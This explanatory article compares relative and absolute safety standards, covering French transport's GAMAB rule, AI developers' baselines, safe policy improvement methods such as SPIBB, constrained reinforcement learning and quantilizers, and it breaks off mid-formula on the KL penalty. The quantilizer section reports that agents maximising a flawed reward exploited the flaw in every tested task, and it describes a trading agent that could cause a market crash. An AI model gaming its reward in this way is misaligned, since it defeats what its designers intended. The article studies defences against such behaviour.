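# Relative and absolute standards for judging whether an AI system is safe enough

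## What relative and absolute safety standards are

A safety standard is a rule for deciding whether a system's risk is low enough for people to use it. Under a relative standard, a new system is safe enough if its risk is no higher than that of something else, called the baseline, give or take a stated margin. Under an absolute standard, a system is safe enough if its risk is below a fixed limit, whatever the alternatives are. A regulator who allows driverless taxis because they crash no more often than human drivers is applying a relative standard. Requiring fewer than one death per billion kilometres would be an absolute standard.

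AI researchers, companies and regulators rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to choose, some algorithms guarantee that newly learned behaviour is no worse than the old. Regulators of vehicles and medical devices compare machines with people or with earlier products. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, often compare a new model with those already on the market. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes a relative test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer can skip publishing certain safety summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Fixed limits are common in aviation and nuclear power but much rarer in AI. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI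 systems statistically, no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI.

### Risk as a quantity

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The wording comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who draft safety standards. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) uses it for automated driving, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses it for AI models. This definition covers only harm, and benefits are considered later, when someone decides how much risk is worth accepting.

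A probability of harm also needs a unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour for an aircraft, a year of operation for a nuclear plant, or a kilometre or a year for a car. The choice of unit can reverse the judgement of whether a system has become safer. If a taxi company halves its deaths per kilometre but drives four times as far each year, its cars kill twice as many people annually. Anyone who reports that a system is "no riskier than before" has chosen one of these units, perhaps without realising it.

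Severity can also be measured in different ways. Koessler and colleagues list deaths, injuries and economic damage as possible scales, along with harmful events such as a successful cyberattack. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each outcome and add up the results. If severity is measured in deaths, this gives the expected number of deaths. That number doesn't show whether people die one at a time or all at once. A system that kills ten people every year, one at a time, has the same expected toll as a system with a one per cent chance each year of killing a thousand. Many industries therefore set several limits, with a lower permitted probability for worse outcomes. The formulas below use a single number because it is enough to show the difference between relative and absolute standards.

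### The two tests

Let R(new) be the expected number of deaths a year from the new system and R(baseline) the number from whatever assessors compare it with. A relative standard then takes one of two forms:

R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + δ

R(new) ≤ k · R(baseline)

Here δ is the margin as an amount, and k is the margin as a proportion. Setting δ to 0, or k to 1, gives the plain rule "no worse than the baseline". If k is 1.1, the new system may carry up to a tenth more risk than the baseline, and if k is 0.5, it may carry at most half the baseline's risk. In automated driving, the requirement that a machine do statistically better than human drivers is called "positive risk balance". *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) found that it was gaining attention over older criteria.

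A margin set as a fixed number and one set as a percentage have different effects when the baseline is very high or very low. A margin of five deaths adds little to a baseline of a thousand, but it lets risk grow sixfold when the baseline is one. A margin of ten per cent permits a hundred extra deaths on a baseline of a thousand and a tenth of a death on a baseline of one.

An absolute standard has no baseline in it:

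R(new) ≤ τ

The limit τ is what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold.

A system can meet either kind of standard and fail the other. Suppose an absolute standard allows at most 10 deaths a year, and a relative standard requires that a new system cause no more deaths than the status quo. If the status quo causes 100 deaths a year, a new system that causes 90 meets the relative standard but not the absolute one. If the status quo causes 1 death a year, a new system that causes 5 meets only the absolute standard, because it is within the limit but five times as deadly as what people have now.

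In both cases, following the absolute rule alone can lead to more deaths. If the regulator rejects the first system and nothing better is available, the old one stays in service and ten more people die each year than would have died with the new one. If the regulator accepts the second, four more people die each year than before, and the absolute rule gives no reason to object. This happens because an absolute test measures only whether the result is tolerable, not whether the change makes matters worse, which is what a relative test measures.

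### An absolute standard in disguise

Under one condition the distinction disappears. Suppose everyone knows that the baseline causes 100 deaths a year, the margin is 5, and nobody will ever update either figure. The relative rule then says only that the new system may cause at most 105 deaths a year. That is an absolute standard with

τ = R(baseline) + δ

or, if the margin is a proportion, τ = k · R(baseline). The baseline has supplied a number and has no further work to do. Whether the regulator writes "no more than five deaths above the present level" or "no more than 105 deaths", the same systems pass.

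The choice therefore matters when one of three things upsets that condition. First, the baseline's risk may be unknown. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that many AI systems replace human or automated systems that were never formally certified, so assessors instead show that the new system is no worse. They can compare the two systems side by side without being able to state the τ that this implies. Second, the baseline may move. If the rule compares each system with the latest one approved, every approval resets the limit for the next. Third, the baseline may depend on what other people do, so a company's limit can rise because a rival released something dangerous.

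### The baselines in use

Six baselines recur in work on AI. Two come mainly from research on learning agents: doing nothing, and the current policy, meaning the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI companies' safety frameworks, lists the other four.

| Baseline | A plain example | What can shift it |
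|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | A cleaning robot breaks a vase that would be whole if the robot had stayed switched off | Events in the surroundings |
| The current policy | A program that chooses insulin doses learns a new rule, which must do no worse than the one it follows now | Each update to the program |
| A human | A driverless taxi crashes no more often than human drivers on the same streets | Slow changes in drivers, cars and roads |
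| The developer's previous model | A company checks whether its new chatbot gives a hacker more help than its last one did | Each release by that company |
| A competitor's model | The company checks its chatbot against a rival's | Each release by a rival |
| The world at a fixed date | The company checks its chatbot against the models available in 2023 | Nothing, once the date is set |

A system can pass against one of these baselines and fail against another. For example, a chatbot that gives a would-be poisoner more help than any 2023 model, but less than a rival's model released last month, is acceptable by the competitor baseline and unacceptable by the fixed-date one. AI developers call the difference between a model's risk and the baseline's "marginal risk". The figure means little unless they name the baseline, and they don't all name the same one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk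 Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts developers' varied baselines with practice in older safety-critical industries, most of which judge systems by criteria they fixed in advance against a stable background.

Sometimes people judge safety against a baseline that nobody has stated. Salem and colleagues explain that for cars with driver assistance, the human driver's abilities implicitly served as the accepted level of risk, because the driver could overrule the machine. That baseline is no longer sufficient once the car drives itself. A 2022 European regulation requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria.

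### Why people compare, and why they hesitate

One advantage of a relative standard is that differences in risk are often easier to measure than total risk. Williams and colleagues explain that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate for frontier models because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence to estimate from. A comparison can still be informative without that estimate.

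Suppose a is the chance that somebody attempts a certain attack in a given year, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds with a particular model's help. The yearly probability of a successful attack is then a · s. Nobody knows a with any confidence, but testers can learn something about s by giving people tasks to do with each model. If they estimate s at 1 per cent for the old model and 2 per cent for the new one, the new model doubles the risk, whatever the value of a. To judge either model against an absolute limit on the yearly probability, they would also need to know a.

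This advantage applies fully only to rules with a proportional margin or no margin. If the margin is a fixed amount, the result still depends on a, because the difference in risk is a · (s_new − s_old). The calculation also assumes that a is the same for both models, which may not be true, since a better-known or more capable model could attract more attempts.

Differences are sometimes harder to measure than absolute levels. In the earlier example, the status quo causes 100 deaths a year and the new system causes 90. If the deaths are independent, chance alone moves a yearly count of about 100 up or down by roughly 10, and the difference between two such counts by roughly 14. One year of data would therefore be too little to establish that the new system was safer, but enough to establish beyond reasonable doubt that it exceeded a limit of 10 deaths a year.

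The first reason to distrust a relative standard is that the baseline may be bad. The test is only as good as the baseline, which may be in use out of habit or because nobody ever examined it. If a hundred deaths a year are intolerable, a system that causes a hundred is not safe just because it matches the baseline.

### GAMAB, a relative standard from the railways

French transport law addressed this difficulty before AI developers did. It uses a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. French law uses the near-synonym GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. In the formula above, GAMAB is a relative standard with δ = 0.

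*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) recounts that France used the principle before Europe adopted a common method for assessing railway risk. A French decree of March 2012 requires that any change to the national rail network leave the network at least as safe overall as it was before. For metros, trams and other urban guided transport, the duty dates from a decree of May 2003, according to STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

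STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) adds conditions to the rule of "at least as good", which alone would let a dangerous old tramway justify a dangerous new one. The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. Matching an unsatisfactory system does not justify putting a new one into service. The builder must also account for progress in engineering rules since the reference system was designed, and either remedy or justify each gap.

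"Globally" allows a weakness in one structural part of a system if another part, or stricter operation or maintenance, makes up for it. But STRMTG doesn't let builders offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram striking a pedestrian. Builders also can't count the lives a new line saves by drawing people out of their cars. If existing tramways of a certain size cause one death a year, a proposed one that would cause five would fail even if it also prevented ten road deaths and so made the city safer overall. STRMTG's reason is that accepting such a tramway would lower the safety of future systems.

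Under France's relative standard, binding technical regulations apply first, followed by recognised engineering rules. A builder proves safety by comparison with a reference system only where no suitable rules exist. The standard therefore relies on many requirements that apply regardless of the reference system.

The same principle now covers driverless shuttles and freight vehicles on set routes or in set zones. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), the reference for an automated road system should be another automated road system that has operated for at least two years with a good record, although a builder may use other kinds of transport as the reference for components they share. Safety gains from people giving up conventional vehicles again do not count. If a new technology has no such reference, the regulations allow a safety study specific to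 the system, in which the builder analyses the hazards directly and may have to set safety targets for the system's functions.

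## Learning algorithms that promise to do no worse than the current policy

After engineers have designed a new system, French transport regulators compare it with an old one. Some reinforcement learning researchers have built this comparison into the learning itself.

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns, where each reward is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If γ is 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts about 36 per cent as much as an immediate one.

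Agents usually learn by trial and error. Where errors could hurt people, as in choosing insulin doses, developers can instead train the agent on records of the policy already in use. In this approach, called offline or batch reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, and must produce a new policy without trying any actions itself.

The obvious method can favor an action because of a few lucky outcomes. It estimates from the records how the environment responds to each action, then finds the best policy for that estimated environment. Suppose the current policy almost never gives a certain dose at a certain blood-sugar reading, and the two patients who received it happened to do well. In the estimated environment that dose always works, so the new policy gives it to everyone with that reading.

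### The guarantee

Safe policy improvement is meant to prevent this. It requires that

Pr( V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where V is a policy's value in the real environment. The slack ζ is the margin, measured in reward. The symbol δ, which stood for the margin in the earlier formulas, here means the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. An unlucky dataset can mislead any algorithm, and a δ of 0.05 allows this to happen at most one time in twenty.

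*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proposes choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline, where the worst case is taken over every environment consistent with the records. This problem always has an acceptable answer, because keeping the baseline gives an improvement of zero. However, it is NP-hard, so in practice only small problems can be solved exactly.

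### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed an approximation that computers can solve quickly. The method, SPIBB for short, works as follows:

1. Count how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the dataset.
2. Choose a cutoff, N, and mark every pair with a lower count as uncertain.
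3. For uncertain pairs, copy the probability that the baseline policy gives to the action.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline policy chooses among four insulin doses with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, and the last two doses fall below the cutoff. The new policy keeps those two at 15 and 5 per cent and gives the other 80 per cent to the better of the first two.

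Laroche and colleagues proved that the resulting policy meets the guarantee with a slack that Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, restate as

ζ = (4·Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log( 2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ ) ) − ( V̂(new) − V̂(baseline) )

Here |X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and Vmax is the largest possible total reward. V̂ is a policy's value in the estimated environment.

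The first term allows for errors in the estimates. Quadrupling the cutoff halves this term. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the agent look further ahead, multiplies it by ten. It also grows with the number of states. The algorithm then uses the data to predict an improvement and subtracts that from the first term. If the predicted improvement is larger than the first term, the slack is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

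The first term can be too large for the theorem to be useful. One of the test environments in the SPIBB paper is a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a γ of 0.95 and a maximum total reward of 1. With a cutoff of 20 and a δ of 0.05, the first term is about 128. No policy in this environment can be more than 1 worse than another, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take a cutoff of about 33 million observations per pair. The evidence for using SPIBB in practice therefore comes from experiments.

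### Average runs and bad runs

In the grid experiment, the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite corner. Each move went in the chosen direction 75 per cent of the time and in another direction the rest of the time. The baseline policy had a value of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy with each method and measured its true value. They reported the mean over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent.

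Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average but often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The baseline policy took some actions so rarely that a large dataset might contain them only once or twice, and the algorithm exploited flukes in those few records. A rival method that penalises rarely tried actions had an excellent mean, but some of its runs on small datasets were disastrous. Another rival, which optimised for the worst plausible environment, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. SPIBB matched or beat the baseline even in its worst 1 per cent of runs, except that it fell slightly short when the cutoff was low and the dataset held only ten journeys.

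Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was poor, ordinary learning was safe, because a bad policy is easy to improve. It also did better than SPIBB on small datasets, because copying the baseline only slowed SPIBB's progress. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs, although "safe" still allowed some loss within the slack.

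A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. The variant loses the original's proof of safe improvement, but it was safer and performed better in most of the experiments. This is partly because a sensible baseline policy mostly takes better-than-average actions, so the data tend to include more of the good ones. When the data came from a random policy instead, the variant did slightly worse than the original.

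The cutoff is crude, since one extra observation can remove all limits on an action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces it with an error budget for each state. Changing an action's probability uses up the budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action, so the policy can change slightly even where data are scarce, and more where there are more data. The method's general bound is weaker and needs an extra assumption, but in the paper's tests the method outperformed SPIBB on average results and safety.

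### When nobody has written the baseline down

SPIBB has to know the baseline policy to copy it. If the data come from doctors, that policy isn't written down. Simão and colleagues estimate it by counting how often whoever produced the data took each action in each state. This adds a second slack term, which shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows. No choice of cutoff can remove it. Otherwise, as they point out, someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a guaranteed improvement on that policy.

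They tested the idea on a simulated helicopter that earns between −1 and 10 points per flight. The table gives the mean score over 1,000 datasets and the score that only one run in a hundred fell below.

| Method | Mean, 3,000 records | Lowest 1%, 3,000 records | Mean, 10,000 records | Lowest 1%, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
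| SPIBB with the true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB with a baseline estimated by a neural network | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |

With 3,000 records, SPIBB's worst runs did worse than the baseline, even when it had the true baseline to copy. With 10,000 records, its worst runs beat the baseline when it had the true baseline, but were still slightly worse when it used an estimated one.

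More recent work has tried to reduce the amount of data needed and to move to larger environments. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to get the same kind of guarantee from less data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks that learn while acting, by keeping each update close to the current policy. Its algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

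### A floor in place of a policy

SPIBB needs the baseline policy but not its value. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead lets the user choose any number as the performance floor and any failure probability δ. Its algorithm returns a new policy only if it can establish, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy's value is at least the floor. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

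The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to pick a single candidate policy and the rest to test it. It tests only one because each additional candidate tested on the same data would have its own chance of passing by luck. The algorithm estimates how much reward the candidate would get, without running it, by reweighting the recorded episodes. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to make the choices in an episode, that episode counts double.

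In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor at the estimated value of the existing policy and δ at 5 per cent. They reasoned that an owner is more likely to let a learning algorithm adjust a working system if it almost certainly won't make the system worse. On a standard task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, their most cautious test could approve an improvement from 900 episodes. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the approvals on that task were mistaken, and there were no mistaken approvals on a grid task or on a digital marketing task that used a company's real data.

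The same algorithm can apply an absolute standard if the user enters a figure from a regulation instead of the old policy's value.

The failure probability δ applies to a single use of the algorithm. The 2015 paper stated that over k rounds the chance of accepting at least one policy below the floor was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At 5 per cent per round, the bound reaches 100 per cent after twenty rounds and so guarantees nothing. The user can also raise the floor between rounds, as in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), where each accepted policy becomes the next baseline.

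### Staying above the baseline while learning

An agent that learns by experiment can do damage before it has a final policy to test. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, addressed this in a simpler setting, the bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to be more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any point. If μ₀ is the average reward of the default option and μ(s) that of the option chosen in round s, the rule is

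μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every round t

This is a relative standard with a proportional margin α, and the agent must meet it after every round. The agent builds up a budget by playing the default and uses it for experiments. Suppose the default earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.1. Each default round then adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the agent has to play the default nine times before its first experiment.

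Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, estimates the budget pessimistically and experiments whenever the budget would stay above zero. It earns less reward than unrestricted learning, and in the worst case halving α roughly doubles that extra loss. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same rule where the default choice varies with the situation.

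### Putting a limit on cost

The main absolute alternative in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. In addition to the reward, the designer defines a cost function, which assigns a number to each harmful event, and a budget d. The agent must then find the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy

expected total cost ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a product and must not hurt people nearby. Its algorithm was the first general method for training neural networks under such constraints with guarantees that hold throughout training. Each step improves the reward while keeping predicted unsafe behavior within a set limit. The algorithm also limits how much the policy can change at each step, because the predictions are reliable only for policies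 close to the current one.

Even so, the guarantee is approximate, because the cost can exceed the limit d by an amount that depends on the permitted step size and on 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that in theory always keeps the cost within the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical, and it needs a starting policy that already meets the limit.

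A constrained problem therefore requires three things that safe policy improvement doesn't. Somebody has to define a cost function that measures the harm. Somebody has to choose the limit d and defend it against people who want a different number. And there must be a feasible policy, meaning one that satisfies the limit. A relative guarantee always has a feasible policy, because keeping the baseline satisfies it.

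Dai and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns from their choices how to score answers. Safe RLHF collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness, and trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below zero.

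Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. They add a test on held-out data, as in High Confidence Policy Improvement, and return the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. They applied the method to three small language models and found that it produced safe models with high probability.

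However, the limit applies to harm scores learned from human comparisons of answers. In Chittepu and colleagues' version, the scoring model learns only from the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five to every score would fit the human judgements equally well, but it would change which language models pass. The limit is therefore less absolute than it looks, because the comparisons alone don't determine where zero lies. The limit also applies to the average score, so a language model can pass despite giving a few very harmful answers if most of its answers are harmless.

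### A driving policy that crashes slightly less

Suppose a baseline driving policy crashes in 2 per cent of episodes and a newly learned policy crashes in 1.9 per cent. If the reward is 1 for an episode without a crash and 0 for one with a crash, and there is no discounting, the baseline has a value of 0.98 and the new policy has a value of 0.981. The new policy therefore passes a relative test, even one that allows no drop below the baseline's value.

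If each crash has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost per episode is 0.1 per cent (d = 0.001), the new policy's expected cost of 0.019 is nineteen times the limit. Over 10,000 episodes, the baseline crashes 200 times on average and the new policy 190 times, while the limit is 10.

If every available policy crashes in at least 0.1 per cent of episodes, the constrained problem has no solution and someone must decide what to run instead. Chittepu and colleagues assume in their framework that "No Solution Found" is a safe outcome, and let the practitioner return to the original model. Here the original policy is the more dangerous of the two, so the assumption holds only if the operator can stop driving altogether or has a safer fallback.

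The example also shows that the permitted crash rate depends heavily on the size of the margin and what it applies to. A slack of 0.005 would allow a policy that crashes in 2.5 per cent of episodes. With the conservative bandit rule and an α of 10 per cent, the share of crash-free episodes could fall from 98 to 88.2 per cent, so crashes could rise from 2 to 11.8 per cent. A margin of 10 per cent on the crash rate itself would allow only 2.2 per cent. The two limits differ this much because failures are rare, so a small fraction of the successes can be several times the number of failures.

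As with the yearly death counts earlier, the small difference is harder to establish than the absolute level. Testers would need more than 100,000 episodes of each policy to be reasonably confident that a policy with a crash rate of 1.9 per cent is safer than one with a rate of 2 per cent. About 3,000 episodes without a crash would show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy met the 0.1 per cent limit, although only a policy much safer than the limit would be likely to complete that many without crashing.

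A policy that lowers the total number of crashes can also cause crashes that the baseline would have avoided. For example, it might prevent 150 of the baseline's 200 crashes and cause 140 new ones, for a total of 190. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) applies a relative standard to each individual. It classes a treatment as unsafe for a person if that person would have a bad outcome with it and a good one without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the method recommends treatment only where the data give strong enough evidence that it isn't unsafe in this sense.

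### Harms that the reward leaves out

So far the reward in the driving example has counted only crashes. If it counted only speed, a new policy could double the crash rate from 2 to 4 per cent and still pass the relative test, without using any slack, because it arrives sooner. The guarantee would still be valid, since it only rules out a fall in the reward.

Including the harm in the reward doesn't fully solve this, because other gains can offset an increase in harm. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each minute saved and loses 50 for each crash. The baseline saves no time and crashes in 2 per cent of episodes, for an average of −1 per episode. A policy that saves three minutes per episode and crashes in 4 per cent of episodes averages +1, so it passes even though it crashes twice as often.

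SPIBB copies the baseline's behaviour where data are scarce. This gives some accidental protection to good habits that the reward ignores, such as slowing down near schools. But where the dataset has plenty of examples of both slowing down and not slowing down, the algorithm chooses whichever gets more reward, so the habit can disappear.

With a separate cost function for crashes, a car can't make up for exceeding its crash limit by saving time. But a constraint, like a reward function, doesn't cover anything its designer forgot. A car could stay within its crash limit and still block ambulances if nobody included that in the cost function.

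### Combining the two

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) combine the relative guarantee with a fixed limit in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They object that SPIBB only assumes its baseline is safe, so they add a "shield" that removes dangerous actions before SPIBB begins to optimise. They use the dataset to calculate a range for each transition probability, then use the worst values in those ranges to calculate each action's chance of leading to an unsafe state before the agent reaches its target. The shield blocks every action whose chance exceeds a threshold θ, including actions the baseline policy would take. SPIBB then improves on this corrected baseline.

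The experiments covered four test environments, with 1,000 runs in each. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield beat the average run without it. The gains were greatest when data were scarce. On a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

The method needs a list of unsafe states and a map of possible transitions, and the designer must choose the threshold θ. Galesloot and colleagues set it at 0.2 in three of their four environments, which is not a strict limit. The threshold applies to each state separately and doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so it doesn't cap the chance of failure over a whole episode. If every action in a state exceeds θ, the algorithm allows those closest to it, and the guarantee no longer covers that state.

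*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline policy known to be safe to keep a more ambitious policy within a fixed limit on expected harm, which the user sets. Data from the baseline determine how far the new policy may depart from it. The method caps how much more likely the new policy can be than the baseline to take any given action. The cap starts out allowing almost no change and is loosened as far as the estimated harm permits. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

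Here the old policy provides evidence and a starting point, while the fixed limit is the standard for what is acceptable. This works only if the old policy already meets the limit. A driving policy that crashes in 2 per cent of episodes could not be the safe starting point if the limit were 0.1 per cent.

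## Staying close to a trusted policy

A limit on expected harm protects only against harms its designer thought to include. A designer who already has a policy they trust, such as the way experienced people do a job, can instead limit how far a new policy departs from it. If the new policy never takes any action more than ten times as often as the trusted one, the expected harm from a decision can rise at most tenfold. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has listed.

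### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a design for an agent in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her example of the problem is an agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, works as follows:

1. Take a trusted distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under the trusted policy. It might record how often human traders make each trade.
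2. Rank the actions by expected utility, the score the agent is meant to raise.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions until they make up a fraction q of D's total probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

With q at 0.01, the agent picks at random from the top 1 per cent of what the trusted policy might do. With q at 1, it imitates the trusted policy exactly. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only actions the trusted policy might take.

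The harm bound follows from steps 3 and 4. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies the probability of each kept action by at most 1/q. Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and let c(a) be the harm from that action, which is zero or more. Since Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. This bound holds for any c, so the designer doesn't need to know c.

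Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has higher expected utility. A policy that took some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted policy would break the bound if all the harm came from that action. Every policy with the guarantee must therefore take each action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does, and the quantilizer takes the most useful actions as often as that limit allows.

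An agent that picks the action with the best mix of utility and normality has no such protection. *When to use quantilization* explains that this kind of agent tends to settle on a single action. If the trusted policy takes that action once in a million decisions, the agent takes it a million times as often.

### The same factor on two baselines

The quantilizer meets a relative standard with a proportional margin, k = 1/q. With q at 0.01, its risk can be up to 100 times the trusted policy's, so the guarantee is reassuring only if the trusted policy's risk is very low. If the trusted policy causes a catastrophe in one decision in a million, the quantilizer causes a catastrophe in at most one in ten thousand. If the trusted rate is one in a thousand, the bound is one in ten.

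These worst cases occur only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1 per cent. If catastrophic actions were spread evenly through the ranking, the rate would not rise. But people would use a quantilizer because they fear that some harmful shortcuts score well.

To guarantee an absolute limit τ, q must be at least the trusted policy's catastrophe rate divided by τ. If the limit is one in 100,000 and the trusted policy's rate is one in a million, q must be at least 0.1. If the trusted policy's rate is one in a thousand, no q works, because even perfect imitation has a catastrophe rate 100 times the limit. Someone therefore has to establish the trusted policy's absolute risk. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below one in a million requires about three million decisions without a catastrophe.

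The bound also covers only harms, so it doesn't stop a quantilizer from losing hidden benefits. Suppose half of the trusted policy's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and half have an unmeasured harm of 1,000. If the harmful half happens to rank higher, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Its expected harm doubles, which the bound allows, but its average result falls from 0 to −1,000. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation guarantees any minimum performance.

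Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the agent received a flawed reward. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward when the aim was to hop. Agents that maximised the reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The tested quantilizers had to learn from recorded examples and only approximated a true quantilizer.

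### Many decisions

Small risks add up over many decisions. If the trusted policy causes an average of one catastrophe per million decisions, it has about a 1 per cent chance of causing at least one over 10,000 decisions. If the quantilizer averages one per 10,000, its chance over the same number of decisions is about 63 per cent.

The bound fails if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the trusted policy takes each one 1 per cent of the time, independently, so the probability of disaster is one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may multiply each action's probability by 100, so it could take all three with certainty. Over n separate decisions, the factor 1/q becomes (1/q)ⁿ.

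The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans. The three-action disaster then has a probability of at most one in ten thousand. But the agent must spread a single factor of 100 over all its decisions, so it can improve much less on the trusted policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a compromise for agents that take a sequence of actions, with an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. It assumes that the unknown harm is a sum of penalties for individual steps. This excludes disasters that depend on a combination of actions, unless the agent's record of its situation includes its earlier actions.

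### The KL penalty in language models

Developers of language models use a softer limit in RLHF. They train the model to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(π/π₀), the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

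The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

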